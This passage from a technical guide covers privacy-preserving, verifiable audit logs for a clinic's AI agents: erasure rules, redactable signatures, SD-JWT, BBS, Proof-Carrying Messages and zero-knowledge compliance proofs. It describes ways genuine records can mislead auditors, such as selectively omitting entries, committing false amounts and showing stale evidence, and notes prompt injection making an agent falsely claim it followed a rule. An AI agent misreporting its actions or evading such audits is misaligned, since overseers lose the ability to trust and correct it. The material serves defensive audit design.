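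Whether destroying the key is enough should therefore depend on who holds the encrypted data. If the clinic holds it, the clinic has little reason not to delete the data along with the key. Destroying only the key is more defensible for backups that will expire in a few months. It is least defensible when outsiders hold permanent copies. The clinic can avoid that situation by giving outsiders only commitments or hashes of whole segments.

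The EDPB's separate draft guidelines on anonymisation may clarify what an organisation can leave in the log. The consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

### The patient's deletion request

The AI Act sets no mandatory retention period for the booking agent's log. If the patient asks the clinic to erase the September entry, the clinic can refuse only for the fields it still needs, for example because the deposit is in dispute. It should erase the symptoms and test result from the log. The patient's medical file is a separate record, which the clinic may have to keep for years.

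The six-month minimum applies to the eligibility agent's log once the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027. Suppose the agent refuses the patient specialist care on 14 January 2028, and the patient asks the clinic on 14 March to erase the log entry. The clinic must respond by 14 April.

| Part of the entry | During the six months | After 14 July, if no claim is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | Erase, because the file number is enough | Already erased |
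| Test result behind the decision | Keep and restrict access | Delete the encrypted text and its key |
| File number | Keep and restrict access | Delete it in the same way |
| Time, tool and decision | Keep | Delete with the January segment |

The clinic can erase the name separately only if it gave the name its own key or stored it outside the chain. If the name is in a readable field that the hashes cover, the clinic must either break the chain or wait until it can drop the whole segment. Waiting would be hard to defend for a name that never needed to be in the log.

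The patient should think carefully before insisting on erasure, because the entry may be the best evidence that the refusal was wrong. The EDPB's good practices include letting people request a copy of their data before deletion and explaining the consequences of deletion. If the patient challenges the refusal, the clinic can keep the relevant fields for its defence. If the clinic no longer needs them, Article 18 lets the patient ask it to keep them for the patient's own claim.

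If nobody brings a claim before the time limit passes, the clinic should delete the test result and file number after 14 July without waiting for another request. The clinic keeps backups of its keys for 30 days, so the erasure could not be complete until 13 August.

The time and the decision would still identify the patient, because the medical file shows who was refused care that morning. The clinic therefore needs to delete the January segment as well. The segment's last entries become six months old on 31 July, so the patient's metadata would stay 17 days longer than necessary. Weekly segments would reduce that delay to less than a week.

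## Signatures that survive redaction

A clinic more often needs to keep a full record and hide parts of it from one reader than to erase details, such as a patient's name, for everyone. An auditor who checks deposits needs the amount but not the test result. The auditor also needs evidence that the visible fields are genuine, which an ordinary digital signature can't provide once even one word has been removed.

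### Why an ordinary signature fails

A signer hashes the whole record and signs the hash, so blacking out a patient's name makes the signature fail. Changing a deposit from 180 to 150 euros has the same effect, so an auditor can't tell from the failed signature whether someone redacted the record or falsified it.

The clinic could ask the signer to sign the shortened record. But the signer may refuse or no longer exist, and would learn what the clinic was disclosing and to whom. If the clinic holds the signing key itself, the new signature shows only that the clinic vouches for the shortened record today.

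A redactable signature avoids this because it stays valid after someone removes permitted parts of the record, and the signer doesn't have to help.

### Signing the clinic's eight fields

Suppose an independent service signs a record each time the clinic's agent acts. Each record has eight fields in a fixed order: time, agent, tool, recipient, subject, body, amount and payment memo.

1. The service draws a fresh random value r for each field and computes a commitment to it: cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ). Including the field's name stops anyone from presenting one field as another.
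2. It arranges the eight commitments in a Merkle tree. The first level is h₁₂ = H(c₁ ‖ c₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The next is h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈). The root is H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).
3. It signs the root and gives the clinic the signature and the eight random values.
4. To hide the subject and body, the clinic gives the auditor the other six fields with their random values, the signature and the single hash h₅₆.
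5. The auditor recomputes six commitments and six tree hashes, including the root, and checks the signature.

The clinic has to supply only one hash because the subject and body are neighbours in the tree. But hiding those two fields isn't enough, because the payment memo also contains the patient's name, and the recipient's address suggests the illness.

| What the clinic hides | Hashes it supplies |
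|---|---|
| Subject and body | 1 |
| Subject, body and memo | 2 |
| Subject, body, memo and recipient | 3 |
| Everything except the amount | 3 |

Each hash is 32 bytes, so even the last two cases add only 96 bytes. With eight fields, a plain list of commitments would work almost as well. The tree matters more for long documents. To show one part out of 1,024, the clinic would supply 10 hashes instead of 1,023.

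A redactable signature scheme must not give the reader a plain hash of the whole original, because an auditor could use it to test guesses at the patient's name. *Modification tolerant signature schemes* (2022) reports that one earlier redactable scheme leaked such a hash.

It also matters who signs, because if the clinic had the signing key, it could draw up a new record with a smaller deposit, sign it and redact that one instead. The service could protect the patient better by signing the root without seeing the fields, but it could then vouch only that the clinic had fixed the contents by a certain time.

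### From removing text to replacing it

Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng introduced signatures that survive redaction in 2001, calling them "content extraction signatures", according to *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022). A student could use one to show an employer the grades on a signed transcript without revealing their age. Johnson, Molnar and colleagues (2002) proposed a similar scheme and called it a redactable signature. In both schemes, anyone who holds the document can remove parts of it without a signing key.

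In 2005, Ateniese and colleagues proposed sanitizable signatures, which let a named party, the sanitizer, replace chosen parts with new text. The clinic's data protection officer could replace the patient's name in the subject line with a file number, and the original signature would still verify. Their scheme used chameleon hashes, and the sanitizer held the trapdoor. Some papers use "sanitizable" for both kinds of signature, so a buyer should ask a vendor whether the product can change text or only remove it.

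Ateniese and colleagues informally described five security properties of sanitizable signatures. *Security of Sanitizable Signatures Revisited* (Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, 2009) gave the first full mathematical definitions of these properties and showed that accountability implies unforgeability.

| Property | What it means | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgeability | Nobody without a signing or sanitizing key can produce a valid signature | A thief can't invent a booking |
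| Immutability | The sanitizer can change only the permitted parts | The officer can replace the name but not the deposit |
| Privacy | The new version reveals nothing about the replaced text | The auditor can't recover the name |
| Transparency | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed the record | The auditor can't tell whether the file number was there from the start |
| Accountability | The signer can prove which party produced a version, and neither can blame the other | If the officer inserts a false file number, the signing service can prove who did it |

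Four of these properties suit an audit record, but transparency, despite its name, conceals changes. If the officer replaced the file number with another patient's, an auditor would see a valid signature and investigate the wrong booking. Accountability would let the signing service prove later that the officer made the change, but only if somebody became suspicious enough to ask.

Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues (2012), in *Block-level Accountability for Transparent Sanitizable Signatures*, made accountability apply to each part of a document separately while keeping transparency. This would identify who wrote the false number but still wouldn't alert the auditor to it. Krenn, Samelin and Sommer, in *Stronger Security for Sanitizable Signatures*, found that the usual definitions of unforgeability, accountability and transparency were also too weak for some uses.

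If a clinic blacks out a line only when a patient has a stigmatised illness, the visible gap can reveal the illness. This is a reasonable argument for transparency, but it is safer to hide the same fields in every record, so that a gap reveals nothing about a particular patient. The clinic should therefore use a redactable signature, or a sanitizable one that marks every change.

### Salted hashes in SD-JWT

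Engineers have already standardised a simple form of selective disclosure, in which the holder of a signed record shows only chosen parts of it. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the SD-JWT format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. SD-JWT is mainly for identity documents. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (Fujie and Suzuki, 2026) reports that EU rules require digital identity wallets to support a format built on SD-JWT.

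SD-JWT uses a list of hashes instead of a tree. The issuer hashes each hideable field's name and value together with a random "salt", which should be at least 128 bits long, and puts the hash in the signed document. The holder reveals the salt, name and value of each field it wants to show. For the clinic's log, the signing service would be the issuer, the clinic the holder and the auditor the verifier.

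The standard hides the names of undisclosed fields as well as their values. This is sensible for an identity card but awkward for a log, because a reader can't tell a redacted amount from a redacted body. The signing service can fix this by leaving each field's name readable and hiding only its value.

Issuers can also add decoy hashes that correspond to no field, so that readers can't tell how many fields are hidden. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys when the presence of a field would reveal something, as with a membership number that only members have. In an audit log, decoys would make it harder to notice what was missing.

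The main privacy weakness is that the signature and hashes stay the same each time the clinic shows a record. Suppose the clinic shows an auditor the time and recipient from a record, and shows a medical researcher only the symptoms from the same record. If the two compared signatures, they could match the symptoms to an appointment and probably to a patient.

The signing service could issue each reader a separate version of each record, with different salts. It would also have to round or vary any times that readers can see. But the service could still recognise every version.

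Signing also makes a theft worse, because a thief who takes the records and salts can prove to anyone that the records are genuine. The clinic can reduce this risk by deleting each salt once nobody can dispute the field. A stolen name would still be harmful, but the thief could not use the signature to prove that the name was in the record.

### BBS signatures

BBS signatures prevent this kind of matching. The signer signs a list of values together. The holder keeps the signature hidden and gives each reader a fresh zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list containing the values shown. Two readers can't tell from the proofs alone whether they have seen the same record, although matching values such as an exact time may still reveal that they have.

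The extra privacy takes more computation. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested a variant called BBS+ on certificates that state which model and tools an agent may use. An agent could use it to prove to another company that it had permission to use one tool without revealing the rest, which might be trade secrets. On an Apple M2 computer, creating a proof that showed six of a certificate's 16 values took 14.7 milliseconds, and checking it took 13.8.

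Zhou's basic certificates, which use ordinary signatures and show the reader everything, took 0.097 milliseconds to verify, about 142 times less than BBS+ certificates that hide values. Verifying a BBS+ certificate with every value shown already took 12.3 milliseconds, so most of the difference comes from the type of signature rather than from hiding the values.

The speed gap with SD-JWT is probably much smaller. A literature review by Wu and Tian, summarised by Fujie and Suzuki, found that BBS+ proofs took about 12 milliseconds to verify and SD-JWT took less than 10 when it disclosed two fields. At Zhou's speeds, an audit of 1,000 bookings with BBS+ would need about 15 seconds to create the proofs and 14 to check them, which is fast enough to be practical.

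Auditors often need to link records, which is a better reason for caution. If the clinic used BBS signatures and hid the record numbers, it could show one correct booking twice and present it as two. The clinic should therefore show record numbers to an auditor and hide them from a researcher. It also couldn't give the researcher an ordinary Merkle proof, because that reveals the record's position in the log.

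### A separate key for each event

Another approach is to encrypt every event and give the auditor only the keys to the relevant ones. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), describes a logging system that does this. It groups events into batches called epochs and derives the keys in two steps:

Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function that nobody can practically run backwards. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys, which open only those events. The auditor decrypts each event and checks that its hash matches the one in the log. The system publishes a hash for every epoch on a public blockchain, so the operator can't later replace the log.

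These keys reveal more than a redactable signature would, because each one opens a whole event. At the clinic, the key that proved the deposit would also reveal the patient's name and symptoms. The tool's name and the time are readable without any key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe including a random value when hashing an event's content, so a reader could probably guess the content and check the guess against the hash.

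The epoch key is a larger risk because anyone who obtains it can derive every event key in that epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the design protects other events when the operator and auditor cooperate, but not when a court compels the operator to hand over the epoch key. Smaller epochs would limit the number of events exposed.

Erasure is also difficult with derived keys. Deleting one event's key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the epoch key. But as the formulas show, the operator could also derive the epoch key again from the master secret. To erase one patient's event, the clinic would have to store the other event keys separately and make sure the deleted one could not be recreated. Independent random keys would take up more space but avoid the problem.

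Without encryption, the complete system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes. The paper reports no measurements with encryption on. Encrypting a short record is normally fast, so encryption probably adds little to the recording time.

| | SD-JWT | BBS | Event keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part the clinic can show | One field | One field | One whole event |
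| Can two readers match the same record? | Yes | Not from the proof alone | Yes |
| Measured cost | Under 10 ms to verify with two fields shown | 14.7 ms to create and 13.8 ms to verify with six of 16 values shown | No measurement with encryption on |
| Main weakness for an audit log | Anyone passing on a record can drop fields | The clinic can show one record twice if it hides the record number | One epoch key opens every event in the epoch |

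The timings come from different tests, so they shouldn't decide the choice. For the clinic, salted hashes are probably the best starting point because they are simple, standardised and can hide single fields. BBS would be worth the added complexity if the clinic regularly gave different parts of the same records to readers who might compare them.

### Committed tool arguments in PCM

Agents may also need to check each other's records. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says that a manager, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200. The second agent has no evidence of the approval except this claim, which may be false because an attacker manipulated the first agent or because its model made a mistake.

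Under Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a separate signing service records each agent's tool calls in a log that the agents can't edit. An agent that makes a claim attaches the relevant records, and the receiver checks them without contacting the sender. PCM never treats a claim as proven if the only evidence is the agent's own report.

For each tool call, the log stores a commitment to the arguments, made with a fresh 32-byte secret, instead of the readable arguments. The service gives the secret only to the agent that made the call. That agent can open the commitments for the calls it needs as evidence and leave the rest hidden.

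Each call has only one commitment, so an agent must reveal all of the call's arguments or none. To prove the deposit to the clinic's bank, the clinic's agent would also have to reveal the patient's name and symptoms, unless each argument had its own commitment.

The receiver also learns the total size of the log and the tool names, times, approvers and policy decisions in the records it receives. Ghosh points out that an opening is permanent. Because the service signs the message that contains it, the receiver can later prove where the information came from.

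A message with one claim and its evidence was typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Verification took about a millisecond. The sender also had to wait about a second for the log to issue a signed summary that included its latest records. That delay wouldn't matter for a booking, but it could add up for an agent that sends hundreds of messages.

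### Showing only the favourable entries

All of these methods let a party mislead people with genuine records. Suppose the clinic's agent paid 40 deposits in September, and three exceeded the 250-euro limit. The clinic gives the auditor only the other 37. Every signature verifies and every amount is correct, but the auditor wrongly concludes that the agent always stayed within its limit.

PCM's own tests show how this can happen. Ghosh wrote 712 false messages of 16 kinds, and PCM accepted ten. In five, a set of software tests had passed, then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender showed only the pass. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice, and the sender showed only the first version.

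Ten out of 712 is 1.4%, but that figure is a poor guide to how often selective omission would work in practice, because Ghosh chose the mix of lies. More importantly, PCM accepted all ten messages in which genuine evidence had gone out of date. Ghosh had stated beforehand that PCM could prove that an event happened, but not that nothing had happened since.

A party can also omit parts of a single record. If a signature allows removing individual words, the clinic could turn "the specialist did not accept the deposit" into "the specialist did accept the deposit" by removing "not".

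Other people who handle the record can also leave fields out. The SD-JWT standard protects each disclosed field but not the choice of fields, so an auditor could drop an inconvenient one before passing the record to a court. An optional feature called key binding prevents this by having the holder sign the exact set of fields it sends and the name of the intended reader. The court could then see that the auditor had removed something, but key binding wouldn't help if the clinic had left the field out itself.

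### Disclosure rules, redaction marks and entry counts

Before anyone knows which entries will be embarrassing, the clinic and its auditor can agree on what the clinic must show. SD-JWT has a limited rule of this kind, which forbids issuers from letting holders hide information critical for checking whether a document is valid, such as its expiry date. In the clinic's log, the time, tool, amount and record number could always stay readable. Bull, Squire and Zheng (2004), in *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for content extraction signatures*, proposed a policy on which parts of a signed document people may extract. If the signing service signed such a policy along with each record, the auditor could reject any record without an amount.

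Rules about fields don't prevent the clinic from leaving out whole entries. The clinic also needs a rule about which entries it must show, such as every payment linked to the disputed file number, including refunds and corrections. People write such rules before they know what the dispute will be about, so a narrow rule may miss the important entry and a broad one exposes other patients.

Ghosh plans a stricter rule for a later version of PCM. The sender would have to include every record from the event it cites through its latest one, and the signing service would link these records so that the sender couldn't skip any. This should expose the failed test, but each later record would add about a kilobyte. A tool call produces at least two records, one for the decision to allow it and one for the result. If the clinic's agent had taken 300 further actions, the receiver would get 600 kilobytes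 or more of records showing when the agent acted and which tools it used. In the meantime, Ghosh suggests that receivers refuse evidence above a certain age, which requires less data but doesn't reveal a change made five minutes ago.

Visible redaction marks help readers detect omissions inside a record. In the clinic's Merkle tree, a reader who knows the order of the eight fields can see which ones are missing. A mark where "not" was removed from the sentence about the specialist would also show that a word was missing. *Length-Hiding Redactable Signatures from One-Way Accumulators in O(n)* (Pöhls, Samelin and colleagues, 2012) describes signatures that conceal how long the original document was. These are useful when the length is sensitive, but a poor choice for an audit log.

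Entry counts are the most useful protection against missing records. If the signing service numbers the deposits separately and signs the monthly total, the auditor can see that the clinic has supplied only 37 of 40. A count of all entries would help less, because the clinic could say that the missing three were harmless database searches.

With a reliable count, the auditor can check a random sample of deposits instead of all of them. If three of the 40 are too large and the auditor picks 10, the chance of missing all three is (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 41%. With 20 picks, it falls to about 12%. The auditor must choose the sample after the signing service has fixed the total, and must treat a refusal to show a chosen deposit as a failed check.

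Counts reveal business information, so the clinic should show them only to an auditor with a duty of confidentiality. The counts also leave out any deposit that never reached the log.

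## Proving that an agent followed a rule without showing its log

Redaction hides the fields an auditor doesn't need, but the auditor still sees the fields needed to check the rule. To check the clinic's spending limit, the auditor has to read that the oncologist charged a deposit of 180 euros, but only needs to know whether it exceeded 250. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the deposit was within the limit without revealing the amount. It can't show that the logged amount is what the clinic paid, or that the clinic logged every payment.

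### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system has a prover, here the clinic, and a verifier, here the auditor. It needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof. This is unrelated to whether a log is complete.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
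- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the secret could produce a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example of a method Claus Schnorr invented. The prover knows a secret number x = 7 and has published y = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Every result below is also a remainder after division by 23.

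1. The prover picks a random number w = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover calculates w + e·x = 38. Powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps here, so it sends only the remainder after dividing by 11, z = 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a·yᵉ. Both sides are 9.

A prover who didn't know x could prepare an answer to only one challenge, and so would succeed one time in 11. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing has almost no chance of success.

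The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone can choose e = 5 and z = 5 first and then compute the value of a that fits. In practice, the prover usually gets the challenge by hashing the value a together with the statement, so it doesn't need a live conversation with the verifier and can't pick a convenient challenge.

### Proving that 180 is no more than 250

The clinic first commits to the deposit with a Pedersen commitment:

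C = vG + rH

Here v is the amount, r is a secret random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers, but no one knows a practical way to find the whole number from the original point and the result. This is the chameleon hash formula in another notation. As long as nobody knows the trapdoor linking G and H, C fixes the amount and reveals nothing about it.

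Pedersen commitments can also be added and subtracted. For the deposit, C = 180G + rH. The auditor knows the limit and can calculate:

D = 250G − C = 70G − rH

D is a commitment to 70, the unspent part of the limit, but the auditor sees neither 70 nor 180. The clinic then proves that the numbers in C and D are both between 0 and 255. That range suits amounts in whole euros because eight binary digits can express every number in it.

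To do so, the clinic writes 180 as 128 + 32 + 16 + 4 and commits to each of the eight binary digits separately. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without showing which. The auditor multiplies the digit commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, adds them, and checks that the sum equals C. The clinic does the same for 70, which is 64 + 4 + 2.

| Amount v | Between 0 and 255? | 250 − v | Between 0 and 255? | Can the clinic prove it? |
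|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Yes | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| 253 | Yes | −3 | No | No |
| 300 | No | −50 | No | No |
| −3 | No | 253 | Yes | No |

An amount of 300 fails because eight binary digits can't represent a number above 255. The remainder, −50, also fails because arithmetic on the curve wraps around, like hours on a clock, and turns it into an enormous positive number that doesn't fit in eight digits either.

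The proof about each digit is essential because, without it, the clinic could use 2 as the leading digit, write 300 as 2 × 128 + 44, and appear to stay in range.

If the limit is a business secret, the clinic can commit to it too. Subtracting C from that commitment still gives a commitment to 70. The clinic would have to fix the limit before the agent starts paying, because otherwise it could choose a limit of 300 afterwards. It should also use a wider range, since a range of 0 to 255 suggests roughly where the limit is.

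### From one deposit to a whole log

Some rules concern several entries at once. The clinic may want to prove that its agent never emailed an outsider straight after opening an unrelated patient's file, which no check of a single number can show. A more general kind of proof can cover the whole log:

1. The clinic commits to every entry, arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree, and gives the root and the number of entries to an outsider. It must do this before it knows what the auditor will ask, or it could adjust the entries.
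2. A programmer writes the rule as a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. For example, b × (b − 1) = 0 is true only if b is 0 or 1.
3. The clinic feeds the entries and their random values into the proving software as private inputs. The software produces a proof that these entries lead to the published root and that all of them satisfy the rule.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the root, the number of entries and the rule.

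The circuit has to recompute every hash in the tree, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the log. SHA-256 takes many additions and multiplications to express, so designers often replace it with a hash function made for circuits, such as Poseidon. A clinic with an existing SHA-256 log would have to accept the extra computation or start a new log.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar approach to automated decisions, such as choosing which taxpayers to audit. A tax authority can't publish its selection rule, because people would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to the rule and later prove that it applied that rule to a particular return. The proof would show that the authority had not invented a special rule for one person, but not that the rule was fair.

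### A working proof gateway

Gopalakrishna built a system in which one agent proves a fact about data to another agent instead of sending the data. In the main example, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a client's order is worth no more than 10 million dollars. The risk agent never learns that the order is worth 7.35 million.

A separate program, the gateway, labels each request with a new random number, the rule, the order and the two agents. Software running alongside the order data creates a cryptographic commitment to the amount and a proof tied to those details. The gateway checks the proof, then adds the commitment, the result and a hash of the proof to a hash-chained log. The company can recheck the decision later without keeping the amount in its audit records.

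The gateway contains no language model, which matters because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that make an agent falsely claim it followed the rule. The agent still can't create a valid proof of a false statement. It also can't register a looser rule, because the gateway accepts only rules signed by the company's governance team.

In Gopalakrishna's detailed results, a proof of one 32-bit range statement took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify on one virtual processor, and was 608 bytes long. Gopalakrishna presents these as the figures for checking a limit, but a limit needs two such statements. Together they involve as many bits as one 64-bit statement, whose proof took 11.5 milliseconds to create and 1.8 to verify, and was 672 bytes long. A full check probably needs about the same time and space, and that time is still very short compared with how long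 a language model takes to answer.

Combining proofs saves space and verification time. A single proof of 16 statements of 64 bits each was 928 bytes long and took 13.7 milliseconds to verify, while 16 separate proofs totaled 10,752 bytes and took 28.5 milliseconds. Creating the combined proof took about 173 milliseconds, so combined proofs are better suited to a later audit than to approving a single payment.

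The clinic's amounts need only eight bits each. Forty deposits need 80 statements, which the method rounds up to 128, for a total of 1,024 bits (128 × 8), the same as 16 × 64. One proof of about 928 bytes, plus the 40 commitments, could therefore cover a month of 40 deposits.

All eleven adversarial experiments gave the intended result. In one, the gateway accepted an honest proof. The others included tests of altered proofs, proofs reused for a different request or a newer version of the rule, rules without the right signature, an edited log entry, and the trick of using 2 as a binary digit. The gateway also rejected 2,000 random forgeries. Gopalakrishna describes the forgery test as a check of the software and not a proof of security, since security depends on the underlying mathematics.

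The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, are two common communication standards, but neither has a field for a proof that an agent followed a rule. Gopalakrishna added one to both and made the receiving software refuse any covered action that arrived without a proof. The refusal is essential because requiring a proof doesn't help if the agent can reach the payment system some other way.

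### Simulated and partly tested systems

Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, also propose that agents prove compliance with a policy. They report no successful attacks in 20,000 trials and a median of 2.79 seconds to create a proof. However, they simulated the proof system instead of running one, drawing each proof time from a statistical distribution they had adjusted to give about that median. The simulated attackers never changed their methods. The results are therefore assumptions about proof time and security, and Gopalakrishna's measurements are much better evidence.

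*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) comes closer to proving something about a log. After an MCP session, an agent proves to an auditor how many messages of each type it exchanged, without showing the messages. Jing and Qi tested sessions of one to 512 messages, each up to 64 bytes long. The time to create a proof grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed roughly constant. For sessions of eight messages, they report an overhead below 4.14% of the communication cost.

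The test is useful evidence that one proof can cover many entries, but its 512 messages of 64 bytes each total only 32 kilobytes. A single email body at the clinic could be longer than 64 bytes. The tested circuit also proves only the format and type of each message, not how much text the model processed or whether the agent's answer is authentic, although the wider design requires both.

The design also has a privacy flaw, because the auditor receives a hash of every message and the hashes don't include a secret random value. As Jing and Qi describe the circuit, a valid message contains only its type, and there are eight types, so an auditor could hash all eight and identify every message's type in order.

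*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a prototype that lets an agent prove that its planned actions satisfy a policy without revealing the plan. Like Jing and Qi's system, the prototype needs a trusted setup, in which someone uses secret random numbers to create parameters for everyone. Anyone who keeps those secrets can forge proofs, so the clinic shouldn't run the setup for its own audit. Gopalakrishna's gateway uses Bulletproofs, a method that needs no trusted setup.

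Zhou instead uses designated-verifier proofs, which convince only one chosen auditor. The auditor could use a secret key to fake such a proof, so nobody else has reason to believe one that the auditor passes on. This protects the clinic if a thief steals the proof, but it also prevents the auditor from using the proof to convince a judge.

Zhou uses these proofs to check whether an agent ran the model it claimed to run. A replay service gives the recorded prompt to the same model, and the prover shows, without revealing either answer, that the new answer is similar enough to the original. The proof doesn't show that the new answer came from that model, so the auditor has to trust the replay service.

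An honest agent could also fail this check. In Zhou's tests, with random variation at the lowest available setting, two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 99% of their characters on average, compared with 17% for Kimi K2.5.

| System | What the proof covers | Time to create | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | One hidden number in a 32-bit range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Adapala and Alugubelly | An action that complies with a policy | 2.79 s, simulated | No measurement |
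| Jing and Qi | Types of up to 512 short messages | Grows faster than the number of messages | Roughly constant |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A plan that satisfies a policy | 352 ms | 309 ms |
| Zhou | Two similar answers of 1,024 characters | 174 ms | 1.3 ms |

The tests ran on different computers, and the 309 milliseconds include starting the verification program each time. None of these measurements shows how much computation it would take to prove that a year of full agent records complies with a rule.

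### When the committed amount is false

Suppose the clinic's agent pays 300 euros and the clinic commits to 150. The clinic can then create a valid proof that the deposit was within the limit. The proof concerns the committed number, and mathematics alone can't connect that number to the bank account. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious obstacle than the cost of proofs.

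The best remedy is to have the system that holds the true value create or sign the commitment. If the booking service signed a commitment to each deposit, the clinic couldn't substitute a smaller amount. The auditor would then have to trust the booking service, which has less reason than the clinic to hide the clinic's overspending.

Where the source can't do this, Gopalakrishna suggests running the proving software in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can issue a signed statement (an attestation) of which program it is running. In the design, the attestation contains a hash covering the commitment and the request, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation, so an attacker can't combine a genuine attestation with somebody else's proof.

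Gopalakrishna tested this only against a mock authority whose signing key anyone could work out. The test shows that the steps fit together, but not that they would stop an attacker. Real hardware would solve only part of this problem, because an attestation identifies the program but not the data it was given. The enclave would also need to connect to the payment system over an encrypted channel that the computer's owner could not read or alter. Gopalakrishna specifies such a connection but has not measured one.

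The clinic could use a simpler check for monthly totals. Adding the commitments to all 40 September deposits gives a commitment to the sum of the deposits. The clinic can reveal that sum and the total of the random numbers, and the auditor can compare the sum with the bank statement without seeing any single deposit. This would expose a deposit of 300 recorded as 150, unless the clinic had overstated other deposits by a total of 150.

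Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that a proof made before an action can show that a request was allowed, but not that the agent then carried out the same request. The clinic's agent could prove that a payment of 180 euros was permitted and then send 300. The payment system therefore has to either accept only the exact payment covered by the proof or issue a receipt that an auditor can compare with the proof.

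They also warn that the circuit may encode the wrong rule. If the clinic intended a limit of 250 euros per patient per day and the programmer wrote 250 per deposit, two deposits of 200 euros for the same patient on the same day would pass. Someone independent should read the circuit before the clinic relies on it.

### Rules that circuits can't express

Gopalakrishna's gateway works well for rules about ranges, thresholds, approved lists and combinations of these. But many of the clinic's most important rules require judgment, such as whether an email gave the oncologist more medical detail than necessary. Nobody can reduce that judgment to a short list of additions and multiplications. A language model could make the judgment and the clinic could log its answer, but the proof would show only what the model answered.

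The clinic could replace the rule with a cruder one, such as a ban on emails longer than 2,000 characters. The agent could then prove that it followed the rule even if it had disclosed an unnecessary diagnosis.

### What an auditor still learns

A proof hides the amount but not the request for the proof. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which rule an agent used, when and how often. A burst of checks against a trading limit reveals that someone is trading. At the clinic, a rule named "oncology deposit limit" would reveal the kind of referral every time the agent used it, so the clinic should give its rules neutral names.

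An auditor who could choose the limit could also work out the deposit by combining answers. The auditor might first ask whether it was at most 127 euros, then halve the remaining range with each question. Eight answers would identify any amount from 0 to 255. A refusal would count as an answer too, because an honest clinic can't prove a false statement. The clinic and its auditor should therefore agree on the rules in advance and test each deposit against only one limit.

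### Proving the model's own computation

None of these proofs shows that a language model produced the agent's decision. In principle, a prover can write the model's whole calculation as a circuit, but the circuit is enormous. Gopalakrishna cites a 2024 paper in which proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took about 15 minutes, roughly 145,000 times as long as the gateway's 6.2 milliseconds.

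Zhou cites a more recent system that needs about two minutes to prove one call to a model with 7 billion parameters. If the clinic's agent called such a model 20 times to book an appointment, proving the calls one after another would take 40 minutes. Leading models are much larger. That delay might be acceptable for a rare and valuable decision, such as settling a large financial trade, but not for routine bookings.

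Even then, the proof would show only that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt, not that the decision was sensible or that the information in the prompt was true.

### Entries that never reached the log

In the previous example, the clinic's agent paid 40 deposits, three of which exceeded the limit. If the clinic leaves those three out before committing to its log, it can truthfully prove that all 37 entries in the log satisfy the rule.

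Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method can confirm that an agent always obeyed a rule by examining only the records that the audited party supplies. The clinic's agent may have made 37 payments in September, all within the limit. Or it may have made those 37 and three more that broke the limit, which the clinic never logged. The clinic can supply the same log in both cases, so a method that reads only the log must give the same verdict. If it confirms that the agent always obeyed the rule, it will be wrong in the second case.

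Zhao applies the argument to signatures, hash chains and copies of hashes held by outsiders. It also covers zero-knowledge proofs, because the clinic could create the same valid proof in both versions of September. The claim is therefore undecidable.

Confirming a claim therefore takes different evidence from refuting it. One reliable bank record of a 300-euro deposit is enough to show that the agent broke the rule, even if other records are missing. To confirm that the agent never broke the rule, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any violation.

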